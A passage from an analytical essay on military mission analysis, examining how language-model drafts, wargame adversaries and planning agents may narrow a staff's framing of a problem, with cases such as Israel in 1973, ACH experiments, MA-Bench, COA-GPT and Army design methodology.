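A model may also produce an enemy that behaves too much like the average one. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a crisis game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The game ran for five turns that covered about a day.

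The attachés and outside experts on Russia found much of the model's play convincing. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude and staged media footage of the boarding. They recognised this mixture of deniable pressure and legal argument as Russian. But they found the model too rational and too steady. It never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate move, and it raised the pressure step by step almost regardless of what NATO did.

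Wolfe gives two reasons. The first is that the prompt penalised escalation and gave weights to Russian institutions without describing Putin's own style. The second is that models tend towards reasoned, consensus answers. The prompt is easy to change, but that tendency probably isn't. Nobody compared the model with a human team playing Russia, so the experts could judge only whether its play seemed plausible.

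Work on simulated people supports the second reason. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people chose a much wider range, with a median of 17. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona", a tendency to give the typical response and suppress the variation found in real populations. For an enemy estimate, the typical response may well be the right one to rank first, but this tendency becomes a problem when the list needs a third or fourth option that only an unusual commander would choose.

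Asking the same model again does not solve this, because repeated runs can share an error. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game, apparently because the model was repeating history.

Using different models may help a little, since Payne's three behaved very differently. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tested eight models in one bargaining game over Greenland, also recommends using several models as a check. It warns that an advisory system built entirely on one company's model concentrates one geopolitical outlook. The study did not have people play the same game, so it can show that models differ but not which judges best.

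Some sources make more favourable claims about models as forecasters. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that its system predicted strategic decisions a year ahead with 73.2 percent accuracy, against 68.4 percent for human experts and 64.1 percent for GPT-4. But the 127 test cases come from 1945 to 2020, and the models' training data may have included the outcomes. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a trained agent mimicked Beijing effectively in a wargame, but as in the Arctic game, it is hard to know what the real government would have done.

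None of this work measured an analyst's estimate of the enemy before and after the analyst read a model's estimate. The Arctic game comes closest. The attachés argued over how to answer a legal claim the model had invented, and its UN protest and staged footage divided them, with some wanting to press on and others urging restraint. A model's version of the enemy can evidently shape what people discuss. But a human opponent does this too, as Wolfe acknowledges, and the attachés were responding to moves in a game, whereas an analyst who reads a forecast can still decide that the enemy will do something else.

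### Israel in October 1973

A staff can fix on an estimate of the enemy without AI, and the standard example is Israel's estimate before the war of October 1973. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This belief, which Israelis later called "the concept", was based on good information about what Egypt's leaders had once thought. But by late 1972, President Sadat had decided on a limited war that did not require those weapons.

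In the days before the attack, Egyptian and Syrian forces massed on both fronts. Israeli analysts explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as fear of an Israeli strike. The Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries. On 5 October, military intelligence still considered war unlikely. That night, a warning from a well-placed source changed the leadership's mind, but the attack began the next afternoon, before Israel's reserves were in place. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, put much of the blame on persistent belief in the concept, though historians also give weight to Egyptian deception.

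Israel had an attack on its list of possibilities, so its error differed from leaving demolition off the list. Under the concept, war had a low starting probability, and most of the reports were no reason to raise it, because an army massing at a canal looks much the same before an exercise as before an attack. The evacuation of the families was a far better indicator, because hardly anyone sends children home for an exercise.

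Recent experience had also strengthened the estimate. In the spring of 1973, Israel took costly precautions against an attack that never came, and the intelligence chief, who had doubted it would, appeared to have been right. An analyst who abandoned the concept at every build-up would have raised a false alarm that spring. One famous failure is not enough to judge how often firm estimates are wrong, because correct estimates do not lead to inquiries.

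The case shows that experienced people can keep a first estimate through days of contrary evidence by finding a reasonable explanation for each item. The Israeli analysts did this without a language model. If they had given one their own assessments from that summer, it would probably have restated the concept in more polished prose, though this is conjecture.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

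The best-known remedy is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method from intelligence work. Heuer, a former CIA officer, set it out in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then goes along each row and marks how well that item fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for one they already prefer.

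ACH has done poorly in tests, though the method makes sense. In their own experiment, Cheikes and colleagues asked 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, to judge three explanations for the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and half used ACH.

Cheikes and colleagues measured the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation and how highly they rated the next round's evidence in its favour. A correlation of 0 would mean that confidence did not bias the ratings. It was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who had never worked as analysts, ACH cut the correlation from 0.77 to 0.19. Among experienced analysts, it made no reliable difference. The groups were tiny, with five to seven people in each of these comparisons,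 but the result is discouraging for a tool designed for professionals. They also mention an earlier test, by Folker, in which ACH helped analysts with one problem but not another.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use this technique or not. Those who used it were less likely to consider base rates (how common each possibility was initially). Related experiments by members of the same research group have found no gain in accuracy from using it.

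The bridge example shows why base rates matter. Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much more likely than others. An analyst who fills in the table for the engineer vehicles but ignores the starting odds treats the three enemy actions as equally likely at the start, and gets a probability of 0.8 for demolition instead of 0.47. The brigade could then abandon a sound plan because of one sighting.

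A staff that takes its columns from a model's draft has a worse problem. If the draft omits demolition, the table does too, and careful marking won't add it. The table can still show, as the arithmetic did, that the list may be missing an option, because a row that fits badly in every column is easy to see on paper.

### The red cell

A red cell can add the missing column because it starts from the enemy's purposes. An officer who plays the enemy battalion commander and has to decide what he wants by noon will soon ask whether he needs the bridge.

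There is much less evidence for the red cell than against ACH. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own estimates, which shows that people believed in the idea but doesn't show that it works. Wolfe writes that experts who play an adversary are fairly effective at times, but are expensive, hard to find and subject to their own biases. The Marines who assumed the enemy followed the same guard routine as they did, for example, would have made a poor red cell.

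A red cell can also lose its value if its members first read the model's enemy estimate, because they are then likely to act out the two options it lists. If a brigade has no officers to spare and asks a model to play the enemy, it should at least use a different model from the one that wrote the estimate. Wolfe recommends that such a model state each turn which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. In the Arctic game, the model's explanations mostly described what a move achieved, so the attachés could not work out what Russia wanted. The rejected alternatives may be the most useful part of the answer, because they could include the demolition.

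### A second estimate

The remedy with the best indirect support is a second estimate by someone who has not seen the first. *Bias by Necessity* found that an anchor influenced people less when they saw it after the background material. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, lists delaying the machine's answer among the measures earlier researchers have proposed against confirmation bias. None of this research had intelligence officers estimate an enemy's actions. A second officer from the same school may also make the same mistake as the first.

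The timing of the second estimate probably matters. In the USS Iowa experiment, the experienced analysts' ratings best fitted the idea that people judge an item when they first see it, not when they later write the judgment down. This finding rests on 12 people. If it holds, an officer who reads the draft at 18:00 and the scouts' reports at 20:00 cannot undo the draft's influence by reconsidering the reports at midnight, so the second estimate has to come before the reports.

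The staff can also change what it asks the model for. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI recommendation changes how much evidence people require before they accept a conclusion, while tools that help them explore alternatives leave that amount about the same as it would be without AI. Two analysts using different kinds of tool could therefore be equally accurate and still make different errors. A ranked list of enemy actions is a recommendation. The staff could instead ask for a table of what scouts would expect to see under each action, which is much less of a recommendation, if it is one at all, and which the staff also needs for the collection plan.

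A second estimate need not take long. While the model drafts, an intelligence officer can write down the enemy's options, a rough probability for each and one sign that would point to it. Suppose the model gives defence 0.67 and counterattack 0.33, while the officer gives defence 0.5, counterattack 0.2 and demolition 0.3. The staff can keep every action on either list. If it averages the probabilities, demolition enters the estimate at 0.15. The report of engineer vehicles, which changed nothing on the model's list, then raises demolition to 0.59, giving the staff a reason to find out what the vehicles are carrying.

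## How the first frame shapes the courses of action

Until the staff briefs the commander, the brigade can add demolition to its enemy estimate with little extra work. After that, officers start building on the estimate and the rest of mission analysis, so a correction means changing their work too. If nobody makes the correction, the brigade goes forward with a mission to seize Bridge A by 06:00 against an enemy it expects to either defend or counterattack. Its papers mention neither the division's crossing nor the chance that the enemy will blow up the bridge.

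### What the staff builds from each product

| Product of mission analysis | What the staff builds from it | Result at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Restated mission and problem statement | Commander's intent and guidance for courses of action | Every plan is an attack on Bridge A |
| Assumptions | Decision points and branch plans | Nobody prepares for a broken bridge |
| Questions for the commander | Tasks for scouts and sensors | Scouts look for the reserve and ignore the engineers |
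| Risks | Criteria for comparing plans | Plans earn credit for speed, but none for keeping the bridge intact |
| Enemy estimate | The enemy's moves in the wargame | The officer playing the enemy never destroys the bridge |

The staff turns assumptions into decisions during the wargame, when it plays each plan against an officer acting as the enemy. Barton suggests posting the critical assumptions where everyone can see them and reviewing them at the end of each turn. If one has become relevant, the staff asks whether it calls for a decision, such as committing the reserve or switching to a branch plan. The staff would review the six-hour estimate for the enemy's reserve this way, but not the assumption that the bridge will survive, because nobody listed it.

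Before the wargame, each plan has to pass general tests. The Marine Corps Association planning card gives five: a plan must be feasible, acceptable in cost, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the other plans. A suitable plan accomplishes the task and the purpose, so this test could expose the error if the restated mission included the division's purpose. But if the mission ends with "to enable future operations", almost any attack will pass. A complete plan covers all the tasks, but the staff takes those from its own list. Three attacks on Bridge A from different directions could count as distinguishable, although all three would fail if the bridge collapsed.

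### Why the later steps can miss the error

Staffs write the comparison criteria during mission analysis, before any plans exist, so that nobody can shape them to suit a favourite. This is sensible, but in Barton's method the criteria come from the same risks as the problem statement, so they share its frame. If those risks include the enemy's reserve but not the loss of the bridge, a plan that seizes the bridge site at 05:00 will outscore a better plan that first captures the firing point for the explosives and finishes at 05:30, even if the staff score both consistently.

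The wargame has a similar weakness, because the officer who plays the enemy takes his moves from the enemy estimate. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) recommends using the event template to consider a broad range of enemy actions at this point. But the template covers only the actions that the intelligence section identified, so the staff would be testing its plans against the same two enemy options it wrote them for.

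A wargame can still reveal many other faults. The U.S. Army's *Defining Conditions for Success* notes that a wargame's usual outputs depend on an understanding of time and distance, relative combat power and the order of events. A staff that works through these will probably notice that the tanks cannot reach the bridge by 03:00. It can then improve its plan to attack Bridge A, and will be more confident in that plan.

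Harrell draws on the Mission Command Training Program, which observes corps and division staffs in large simulated battles called Warfighter exercises. In most of these exercises, divisions publish the planners' rough plan without conducting course-of-action analysis, the step that contains the wargame.

### Three plans from one frame

Several courses of action give the commander some protection against a bad plan, but less when they all share a frame. Suppose the frame has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and every plan built on a wrong frame fails. Each plan also has a 20 percent chance of failing for its own reasons, such as a blocked road.

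chance that one plan fails = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

chance that three plans from one frame all fail = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.31

chance that three plans from three independent frames all fail = 0.44³ = 0.09

When all the plans come from one frame, the staff has no workable plan 31 percent of the time. When they come from independent frames with the same error rates, this happens 9 percent of the time. Adding more plans from the first frame hardly helps, because even ten of them would all fail 30 percent of the time. Two plans from two independent frames would both fail only 19 percent of the time, so a second reading of the problem lowers the risk more here than any number of extra plans from the first frame.

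These error rates are invented, and real frames are rarely independent, since officers on one staff read the same order and attended the same schools. If the three frames were identical half the time, all the plans would fail about 20 percent of the time. A plan built on a wrong frame may also still work, because the enemy may leave the bridge standing.

The staff also has to recognise the workable plan when it has one. A plan to repair Bridge B would score badly on criteria written for the seizure of Bridge A. To benefit from a second frame, the staff therefore needs at least one criterion taken directly from the division's purpose, such as the hour when the division's first vehicles can cross.

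### How much a model's mission analysis leaves out

Nobody has measured how often a model's frame is wrong, but *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's mission analysis misses. It gave twenty language models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve planning documents, and had them write mission analysis briefs under the joint planning process. Another model then graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that planning experts wrote.

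The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the models, briefs met 58 percent of the positive requirements when a single document stated the answer, and 33 percent when the writer had to infer it. About 60 percent of the failures were outright omissions. One brief, by Claude Opus 5, listed a hostile regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of its killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians, the commander's chosen approach, would weaken the regime. A brigade's brief could similarly mention the enemy's engineers and the division's crossing on different pages without connecting them.

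The results by product matter most for later planning. Models scored highest on constraints (72 percent) and on the higher headquarters' mission and intent (66 percent). The second score is somewhat reassuring about missing purposes, though models still failed to meet a third of those requirements. They scored only 38 percent on decision points and the places to watch, and 31 percent on the questions the commander needs answered. Scouts work from those questions, so the drafts are weakest in the products most likely to lead to evidence against the frame. Models also often presented uncertain reports as facts. In the brief's section on known facts, they made 44 percent of the specific mistakes graders were looking for.

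There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so a tired brigade staff might score higher or lower than 62 percent. When a majority of the four human planners agreed on a verdict, the grading model matched it 78 percent of the time. A 3,000-word limit cut many briefs short, and scores rose without it, although the two weakest products were just as weak in briefs that never reached the limit. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning tools, but low scores for every model would do little to promote them.

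Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues write that a judgment missed at this stage carries through the plan. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They graded the briefs but had no one plan from them.

### Agents that work from other agents' summaries

Two students at the Command and General Staff College built a system that shows how software can pass an omission along. As Weist and Kepley describe it in Small Wars Journal, the general agent received all the scenario's documents, while the IPOE agent received only the base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine. A third agent wrote the problem statement from those two agents' outputs, and the agent that assembled the brief had no direct access to the original documents.

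Suppose the division's engineer annex reports that the enemy has stockpiled explosives near the river. The IPOE agent never receives that annex. The general agent does, but if its summary omits the explosives, the third agent cannot use that information in the problem statement, and the fourth cannot restore it to the brief. Even careful summaries lose material this way. If three agents in a row each keep nine out of ten important points, about 73 percent reach the final brief, and its reader cannot tell from it what is missing.

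Human staffs also divide up the reading, and an executive officer often works from other people's summaries. But he can open the engineer annex when something puzzles him, and the engineer can interrupt him. Weist and Kepley's comparison of the third agent to an executive officer is a fair description of the agent's job but overlooks both possibilities.

They did not trace any omission from one agent to the next. But the brief lacked risk assessments, so the third agent may have written its comparison criteria without the list of risks they were meant to come from. A fairly simple improvement would be to give the last agent the full order and have it list what the brief omits. Someone would still have to check that list, because an agent running on the same model might overlook a line that was already left out of the brief.

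### COA-GPT and its successors

In *COA-GPT*, an early planning system, the software started after the frame was complete. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had versions of GPT-4 write courses of action for a river crossing in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The user supplied the mission, which was to move forces east over several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective on the far side. The prompt also named four usable bridges and gave the position of every unit on both sides.

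The model had to give each friendly unit one of two commands, both forms of attack. It could not choose to repair a bridge, wait for a scout's report or question the mission. The enemy's ground forces moved to fixed defensive positions at the three main crossings and fired on whatever came within range, while its aircraft flew a set patrol. The plans were therefore never tested against an enemy that adapted.

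The scoring followed the same outline. A plan gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. As Goecks and Waytowich describe it, the score gave no points for seizing the objective, which was the final part of the mission. A plan could score well by fighting at the river without ever reaching the objective.

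Within these limits the system worked well. It wrote plans in seconds, and the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods without human help. After two rounds of human feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score, though it lost more of its own units. The feedback was the same each time and changed the plan but not the mission. The first round told the system to send its aircraft against the enemy's aircraft, and the second told it to send a scout to one bridge and split the ground force between two artillery targets.

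Goecks and Waytowich set out to speed up course-of-action development, so they reasonably took the mission as given. They also planned to replace the fixed enemy with one that had intentions and a strategy. But their results cannot show whether a faster generator helps a staff that has misunderstood its mission.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, objects that the system assumes perfect knowledge of every unit's position and leaves out the friction of war. He also warns that counting enemy losses repeats the mistake the United States made with body counts in Vietnam. Yet he sees a crucial advantage in a system that can produce dozens of plans from one starting configuration, when a staff usually has time for two or three. More plans help if the main danger is a poor plan, but if the problem is the frame, the 30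 percent in the example stays the same because every plan starts from it.

Later systems have improved how plans are tested more than how the problem is framed. *IFPV* (2026) describes agents that turn a commander's intent into actions for individual units, then test the plan against a simulated adversary. It reports 19.4 percent better mission success and 41.7 percent lower operational cost than a model that plans in a single step. A suitably designed adversary could expose a plan that works only against a static defence, but the process still begins with the commander's intent. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) names explainability, security and robustness as problems that still limit the use of such systems, but a system that solved all three could still plan for the wrong mission.

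### From one headquarters to the next

Battalions receive the brigade's frame in the warning order, before the brigade staff has drawn up a course of action. If the mission in that order is "seize Bridge A", one battalion may start planning an assault while another arranges fire support for it. Changing the mission three hours later would mean correcting several staffs, each with an interest in keeping the work it has already done.

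The custom of treating a superior's assumptions as facts makes the battalions less likely to question what they receive. Older joint doctrine supported the custom but also called for subordinate commanders to challenge any assumption that looked unrealistic. A battalion with an hour to plan will find it much easier to accept the assumptions than to challenge them.

The Army also wants a shared enemy estimate. The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes shared understanding as the point when subordinate intelligence officers concur with the higher headquarters' assessment after deliberate discussion. This agreement is valuable if each officer has examined the evidence. Suppose a division and a brigade would each miss the possibility of demolition 30 percent of the time. If they work independently, both miss it 9 percent of the time. If the brigade adopts the division's estimate, both miss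 it 30 percent of the time, though the written estimates would show the same agreement.

A language model can make a brigade's estimate look independent when it is largely adopted from the division's. Suppose the division drafts its estimate with a model, and the brigade gives the same model the division's order and asks for its own estimate. The brigade's version may have different wording and a new ranking table, but it comes from the same system and is partly based on the text the model wrote for the division. This is an inference, because no published account documents an error passing between two headquarters this way. Using a different company's model may not make the brigade's estimate independent. In the benchmark by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, every model did worse on inferred judgments than on stated facts, though they may not all have missed the same ones.

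Having units frame the problem differently also has drawbacks. The Army's article on defining conditions warns that when conditions are unclear, separate echelons make their own assumptions and lose their shared understanding. A battalion that independently decides to cross at Bridge B could ruin the division's traffic plan. Any independent reading should come before the commander approves the mission. A battalion that disagrees later should raise the matter with the brigade and keep following its orders until it gets an answer.

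Within a large headquarters, a handover between planning teams is another chance to catch the error. Harrell reports that divisions typically hand over a plan by putting digital files in a folder. He recommends a briefing over a map, which can take fifteen minutes, because a new team asks questions that the original planners have stopped asking. He also wants the receiving team to recheck the planning assumptions against current reports. Some units instead have one officer follow the plan from team to team, which avoids the briefing but means that nobody new to the plan examines it.

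### Where a commander can still reject the frame

The commander does not depend entirely on the staff, which is the best argument against worrying about a first draft. Barton points out that a battalion commander has probably already discussed the operation with the brigade commander. Likewise, the commander of the brigade at the river may have heard about the crossing from the division commander in person, and could then ask why the rest of the mission is missing from a slide that lists only "seize Bridge A".

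As a junior officer, Barton twice saw a commander berate a staff over its problem statement. In one case, the executive officer had presented the statement in a bored voice and waited to change the slide. Barton later concluded that the commanders had understood how closely the statement was tied to the risk of failure and death. He does not say what was wrong with either statement, or whether the staffs then reframed the problem.

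A good commander's intent can also limit the damage. Barton advises against tying its key tasks and end state to a particular route or objective, because subordinates need to know what to do if, for example, a bridge is gone. He cites the airborne landings of June 1944, when few units landed in their planned drop zones but the troops still blocked the approaches to Utah Beach. If the brigade's intent includes getting the division across the river, a battalion commander who finds Bridge A destroyed has a reason to look for another crossing site. This works only if the commander writes the purpose himself or notices that the staff's draft lacks it.

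After receiving the order, subordinate commanders give their superior a back brief, in which they explain how they will carry it out, and then hold a rehearsal. Harrell recommends both for each phase of an operation. If the brigade commander's back brief to the division described an attack that puts heavy artillery fire on the bridge, the division commander would have good reason to stop him. A rehearsal at 23:00 can still change how the brigade attacks, but it may be too late to change where the division crosses, because the engineers had to start work on Bridge B an hour earlier.

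Even if the mission analysis briefing caught and corrected only half of all wrong frames, the chance that three plans from one frame all fail would drop from 31 to 16 percent. No one has published a count of how often briefings do this, with or without a model's draft. The Mission Command Training Program is well placed to start one. It observed four Warfighter exercises in fiscal year 2024, and *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026) reports five more the following year. Its observers could keep the problem statement from before each briefing, compare it with the version the commander approved, and note whether the change affected the scope or only the wording.

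## Design methodology and the reframing of a problem

If the commander rejects the frame at the briefing, the staff needs another account of the problem to plan from. The staff can develop one with design methodology, a set of methods in US doctrine for understanding an unfamiliar problem before detailed planning. Reframing, one of its activities, means replacing an account that no longer fits.

Shin and colleagues explain reframing with the example of office workers who complain about slow lifts. Making the lifts faster would be unsafe, but if the problem is redefined as the frustration of waiting, a more pleasant waiting area may be enough. The brigade makes the same kind of change when it asks how to get a division across the river instead of how to take Bridge A.

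### Why the services adopted design in 2010

The 2010 edition of the U.S. Army's Field Manual 5-0, *The Operations Process*, brought design into Army doctrine and justifies it with a case from Iraq. In March 2003, three division commanders received orders to advance from Kuwait, defeat the Iraqi army and seize key cities. They knew this kind of task and planned it with the MDMP. Soon after they had finished, they received new instructions to "establish a safe and secure environment" in Baghdad and two provinces. This task was unfamiliar, and they had to work out what the problem was before they could plan. The manual calls the first problem structured and the second ill-structured, and credits the commanders with using design intuitively.

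In *Unleashing Design*, Army officers Cardon and Leonard (2010) wrote that the Army's planning procedures were very good at solving problems but did not always solve the right one. By their account, two earlier remedies had failed. Effects-based operations, which analysed a conflict as a system of connected parts, worked for the Air Force but worked poorly for operations among civilians. Systemic operational design was too complicated for most commanders. In *Design Doctrine In Military Planning*, Dufresne (2018) traces systemic operational design to the Israeli military and calls it the parent of the American design method.

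When the U.S. Marine Corps revised its planning manual in August 2010, it renamed the first step from "mission analysis" to "problem framing". According to the foreword, the new name better conveys the step's purpose, which is to understand the problem, the environment, the enemy and the reason for the operation. The manual also shows why experience may not be enough. The 1991 Gulf War did little to prepare I Marine Expeditionary Force, a large Marine formation, for the Los Angeles riots or Somalia, and in each case planners started with little more than terse directives and news reports.

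The Army withdrew its 2010 Field Manual 5-0 in 2012 but kept design in other publications, under the name Army design methodology. When Field Manual 5-0 returned as a planning manual, it included material from one of those publications, according to the U.S. Army.

### From the environment to an approach

The Lightning Press' *Army Design Methodology (ADM)*, an extract from a commercial handbook on Army doctrine, lists five activities: framing the operational environment, framing the problem, developing an operational approach, moving to detailed planning, and reframing. Doctrine prescribes no fixed order, and a team may return to one activity because of what it learns in another.

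The 2010 manual describes the first three in the most detail. The commander picks a small team of planners, subject experts and people whose job is to challenge the others. To frame the environment, the team describes how the situation arose, what it is now and where it may be heading. It identifies the people and groups involved, what each tends to do if left alone, and how the relations between them might change. It also describes the conditions it wants at the end. At the river, this description would include the division's other brigades, the townspeople on both banks and whoever operates the dam upstream, none of whom are mentioned in the line ordering the brigade to secure Bridge A.

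The team frames the problem by comparing the present with the desired end state and looking for tensions, which are points where people's aims conflict. Tensions can hinder or help the change the commander wants. For example, the enemy needs Bridge A while it has troops on the near bank and may want to destroy it once they have withdrawn across it, but the division needs the bridge standing throughout. The brigade learns more from a problem statement that includes this conflict than from "defeat an enemy battalion and seize Bridge A".

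The operational approach is a broad description of how to get from the present conditions to the desired ones. It is less specific than a course of action and need not assign units or times. The brigade might decide to keep the enemy's troops busy on the near bank, so that the enemy still needs the bridge, while engineers prepare Bridge B in case the first bridge is lost anyway. The staff then works out courses of action within that approach. The Army War College team that adopted Donovan's under-resourced plan was at this conceptual stage and had not yet begun detailed planning.

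Design also gives a commander a reason to question the order. Under the 2010 manual, a commander who finds the guidance unclear or its goals out of reach must not ignore it, but should discuss it with the superior who gave it. That discussion is easier at the start of planning than after the warning order has gone out.

In design, planners write the problem statement after a good deal of argument. A language model can produce a sentence of the same form from the order alone, and readers cannot tell from the sentence whether anyone had the argument. A model can also make the early work look more thorough than it is. The manual warns that a diagram of the people involved can become so complicated that it gives little insight and inhibits thought. A model will supply fifty names for such a diagram in a minute, while a planner drawing it by hand is likely to stop before reaching that many.

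### When to reframe

Cardon and Leonard give three triggers for reframing. The last column below shows what would probably happen if the brigade were still working from its narrow mission.

| Trigger | Example at the bridge | Effect if the frame is "seize Bridge A" |
|---|---|---|
| A major event changes the situation | The enemy blows up a span at 04:00 | Everyone notices, but Bridge B can no longer be ready by 06:00 |
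| A scheduled review reveals a major problem | At 20:00 an officer compares the plan with the division's order | The officer finds the missing purpose, provided he reads the order and not the staff's summary of it |
| Assessment casts doubt on the current understanding of the problem | Scouts report engineer vehicles at the bridge | The staff may see nothing in the report that affects an attack |

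The Lightning Press describes a similar standard in later doctrine. The commander may reframe if the operational approach is no longer feasible or acceptable within the higher commander's intent, or if the environment changes significantly. Reframing can lead to a new problem statement and an entirely new planning effort.

A frame that was wrong from the start may set off none of these triggers in time. Staffs assess progress with measures that come from the frame, so a brigade that measures its distance from Bridge A will record steady progress until the bridge is demolished. The scheduled review is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on bad news, which is a good reason to set its time in advance. When the commander approves the mission, the staff could also list two or three reports that would make it reopen the problem, such as a sighting of engineer vehicles at the bridge. This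 extends the doctrine, and it depends on someone having thought of demolition.

Cardon and Leonard add that reframing matters as much after success, when organisations feel less need for it. Suppose the brigade takes Bridge A at 03:30 almost without a fight. Under the narrow mission this is a success, but the brigade would see the same thing if the enemy had withdrawn in order to blow up the bridge with tanks on it.

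A model could make reframing less painful, because staffs resist it partly to protect finished work. A staff that can issue a warning order within an hour, as the brigade at Fort Polk did, loses less work when it reframes the problem, but battalions that have begun to plan from the old mission still lose theirs. If the staff gives the model its earlier papers and asks whether the frame still holds, the answer will probably start from the old frame.

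### Whether every problem needs design

Cardon and Leonard claimed that design applies "at any level, in any situation". The Marine Corps manual likewise describes it as suitable for strategic, operational and tactical problems. But Dufresne, a Marine major who wrote his paper as a student at the Naval War College, thinks design works best for theatre commanders, who are responsible for a whole region. He also thinks doctrine prescribes it at lower levels where staffs may not need it.

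Dufresne illustrates his case with Iraq. In 1991 the United States achieved its military aims but did not identify Saddam Hussein's regime as the strategic problem. In 2003 it removed the regime, but planners still understood Iraq as it had been in 1991, and the collapse that followed surprised them. The example shows how much harm a wrong frame can do at the strategic level, but it is weaker evidence that design would have found the right frame, which is much easier to see afterwards.

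He also argues that the Army lost the point of design when it turned a theory into a procedure. The original theorists held that no one can impose a chosen end state on a society, because intervention only makes its future better or worse. In the Army's version, planners set the desired end state early and then link actions to it in a line. This may be a serious fault in a plan to stabilise a province, but it hardly matters at the river, where the end state is plainly to have the division on the far bank.

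Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the level of command with the kind of problem. The Army's definition of design covers complex, ill-structured problems, and according to the 2010 manual, brigades and battalions will need design more often when they operate in one place for a long time. Keeping order in a town for a year is an ill-structured problem for a brigade, while crossing a river by 06:00 mostly is not. The brigade making the crossing also has less than two hours for mission analysis, which leaves no time for a design team. It still has to ask what the crossing is for, since a structured problem can also be the wrong one to solve.

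Dufresne's own recommendation narrows the gap further, because he wants the joint planning process to combine problem framing with mission analysis, roughly as the Marine Corps has already done.

It is harder for a staff to tell which kind of problem it has. In 2003 the division commanders could tell because the task was strange to them. Difficulty is a useful signal, because a staff that spends an hour failing to write a problem statement learns something about the problem. A model will write one in seconds for a river crossing or a civil war, so a staff that starts from the model's draft may lose that signal.

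### What designers gained from GPT-4o

In the reframing experiment by Shin and colleagues, using GPT-4o made no significant difference to the novelty or usefulness of designers' frames. How far this result can be relied on depends on the details of the experiment.

They recruited 456 people and analysed 280. They excluded people who failed attention checks, used the wrong format, spent less than ten minutes on the task, or had access to the model but did not use it. The last rule could apply only to the groups with a model, so the final groups differed slightly from those assigned at random. In the final sample, 218 people used GPT-4o in one of three ways and 62 worked alone. Everyone had to complete the same sentence template, which for the brigade might read: "If the problem of taking Bridge A is approached as if it were the problem of opening a route for the division, then the direction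 of solutions could be to prepare several crossing sites."

The 15 expert raters were chosen from the same pool of participants for their scores on a quiz about reframing. Each rated 36 frames, so each frame received about two ratings. Two people can easily disagree about whether an idea is novel, and noisy ratings make a small benefit harder to detect.

Participants nevertheless thought the model helped. They scored it between 61 and 65 on a standard index of support for creative work, whose developers consider scores from 50 to 90 good. But 93 of the 218 reported trouble building on the model's ideas, most often because the ideas were not new. Those who followed the nine-step method were the most likely to say the model helped them examine the problem, yet their frames were rated no better than anyone else's. Planning staffs should therefore be wary of judging such a tool by how useful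 their officers say it is.

Among designers who used the model, the novelty gap between the more and less competent was 12.5 percent, with three right answers out of five on the quiz as the dividing line. Shin and colleagues conclude that the model widened the gap between designers. But the group that worked alone was less than a third as large, so a similar gap there could have gone undetected, and Shin and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether the two gaps differed. Neither group showed a significant gap in usefulness. Their conclusion about novelty is plausible, because someone who understands reframing can discard a dull suggestion and work on a promising one, but it needs a firmer test.

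The null result cannot show that designers anchored on the model's frames, because the experiment measured how good the frames were, not how close they were to the model's suggestions. Scores would have stayed the same if designers had ignored the model, or if they had copied it closely and its frames were about as good as their own. Shin and colleagues suspect that novices accepted the first suggestions too readily, but they call for laboratory observation to find out what designers did with them. One participant's comment fits that suspicion: "I didn't have to think very hard since the AI did everything".

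The study also tested only one model, GPT-4o, in August 2024, and used everyday problems. Newer models may do better. Military planners might gain more, because a model can supply doctrine they have forgotten, or less, because they may need to question that doctrine.

### Three roles at US Forces Japan

The most encouraging account of reframing with a model comes from the headquarters of US Forces Japan. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) describes how he and other planners there used language models in campaign planning. They worked mostly on classified networks with Claude Sonnet, through the Maven Smart System, and experimented with other models through the Ask Sage service.

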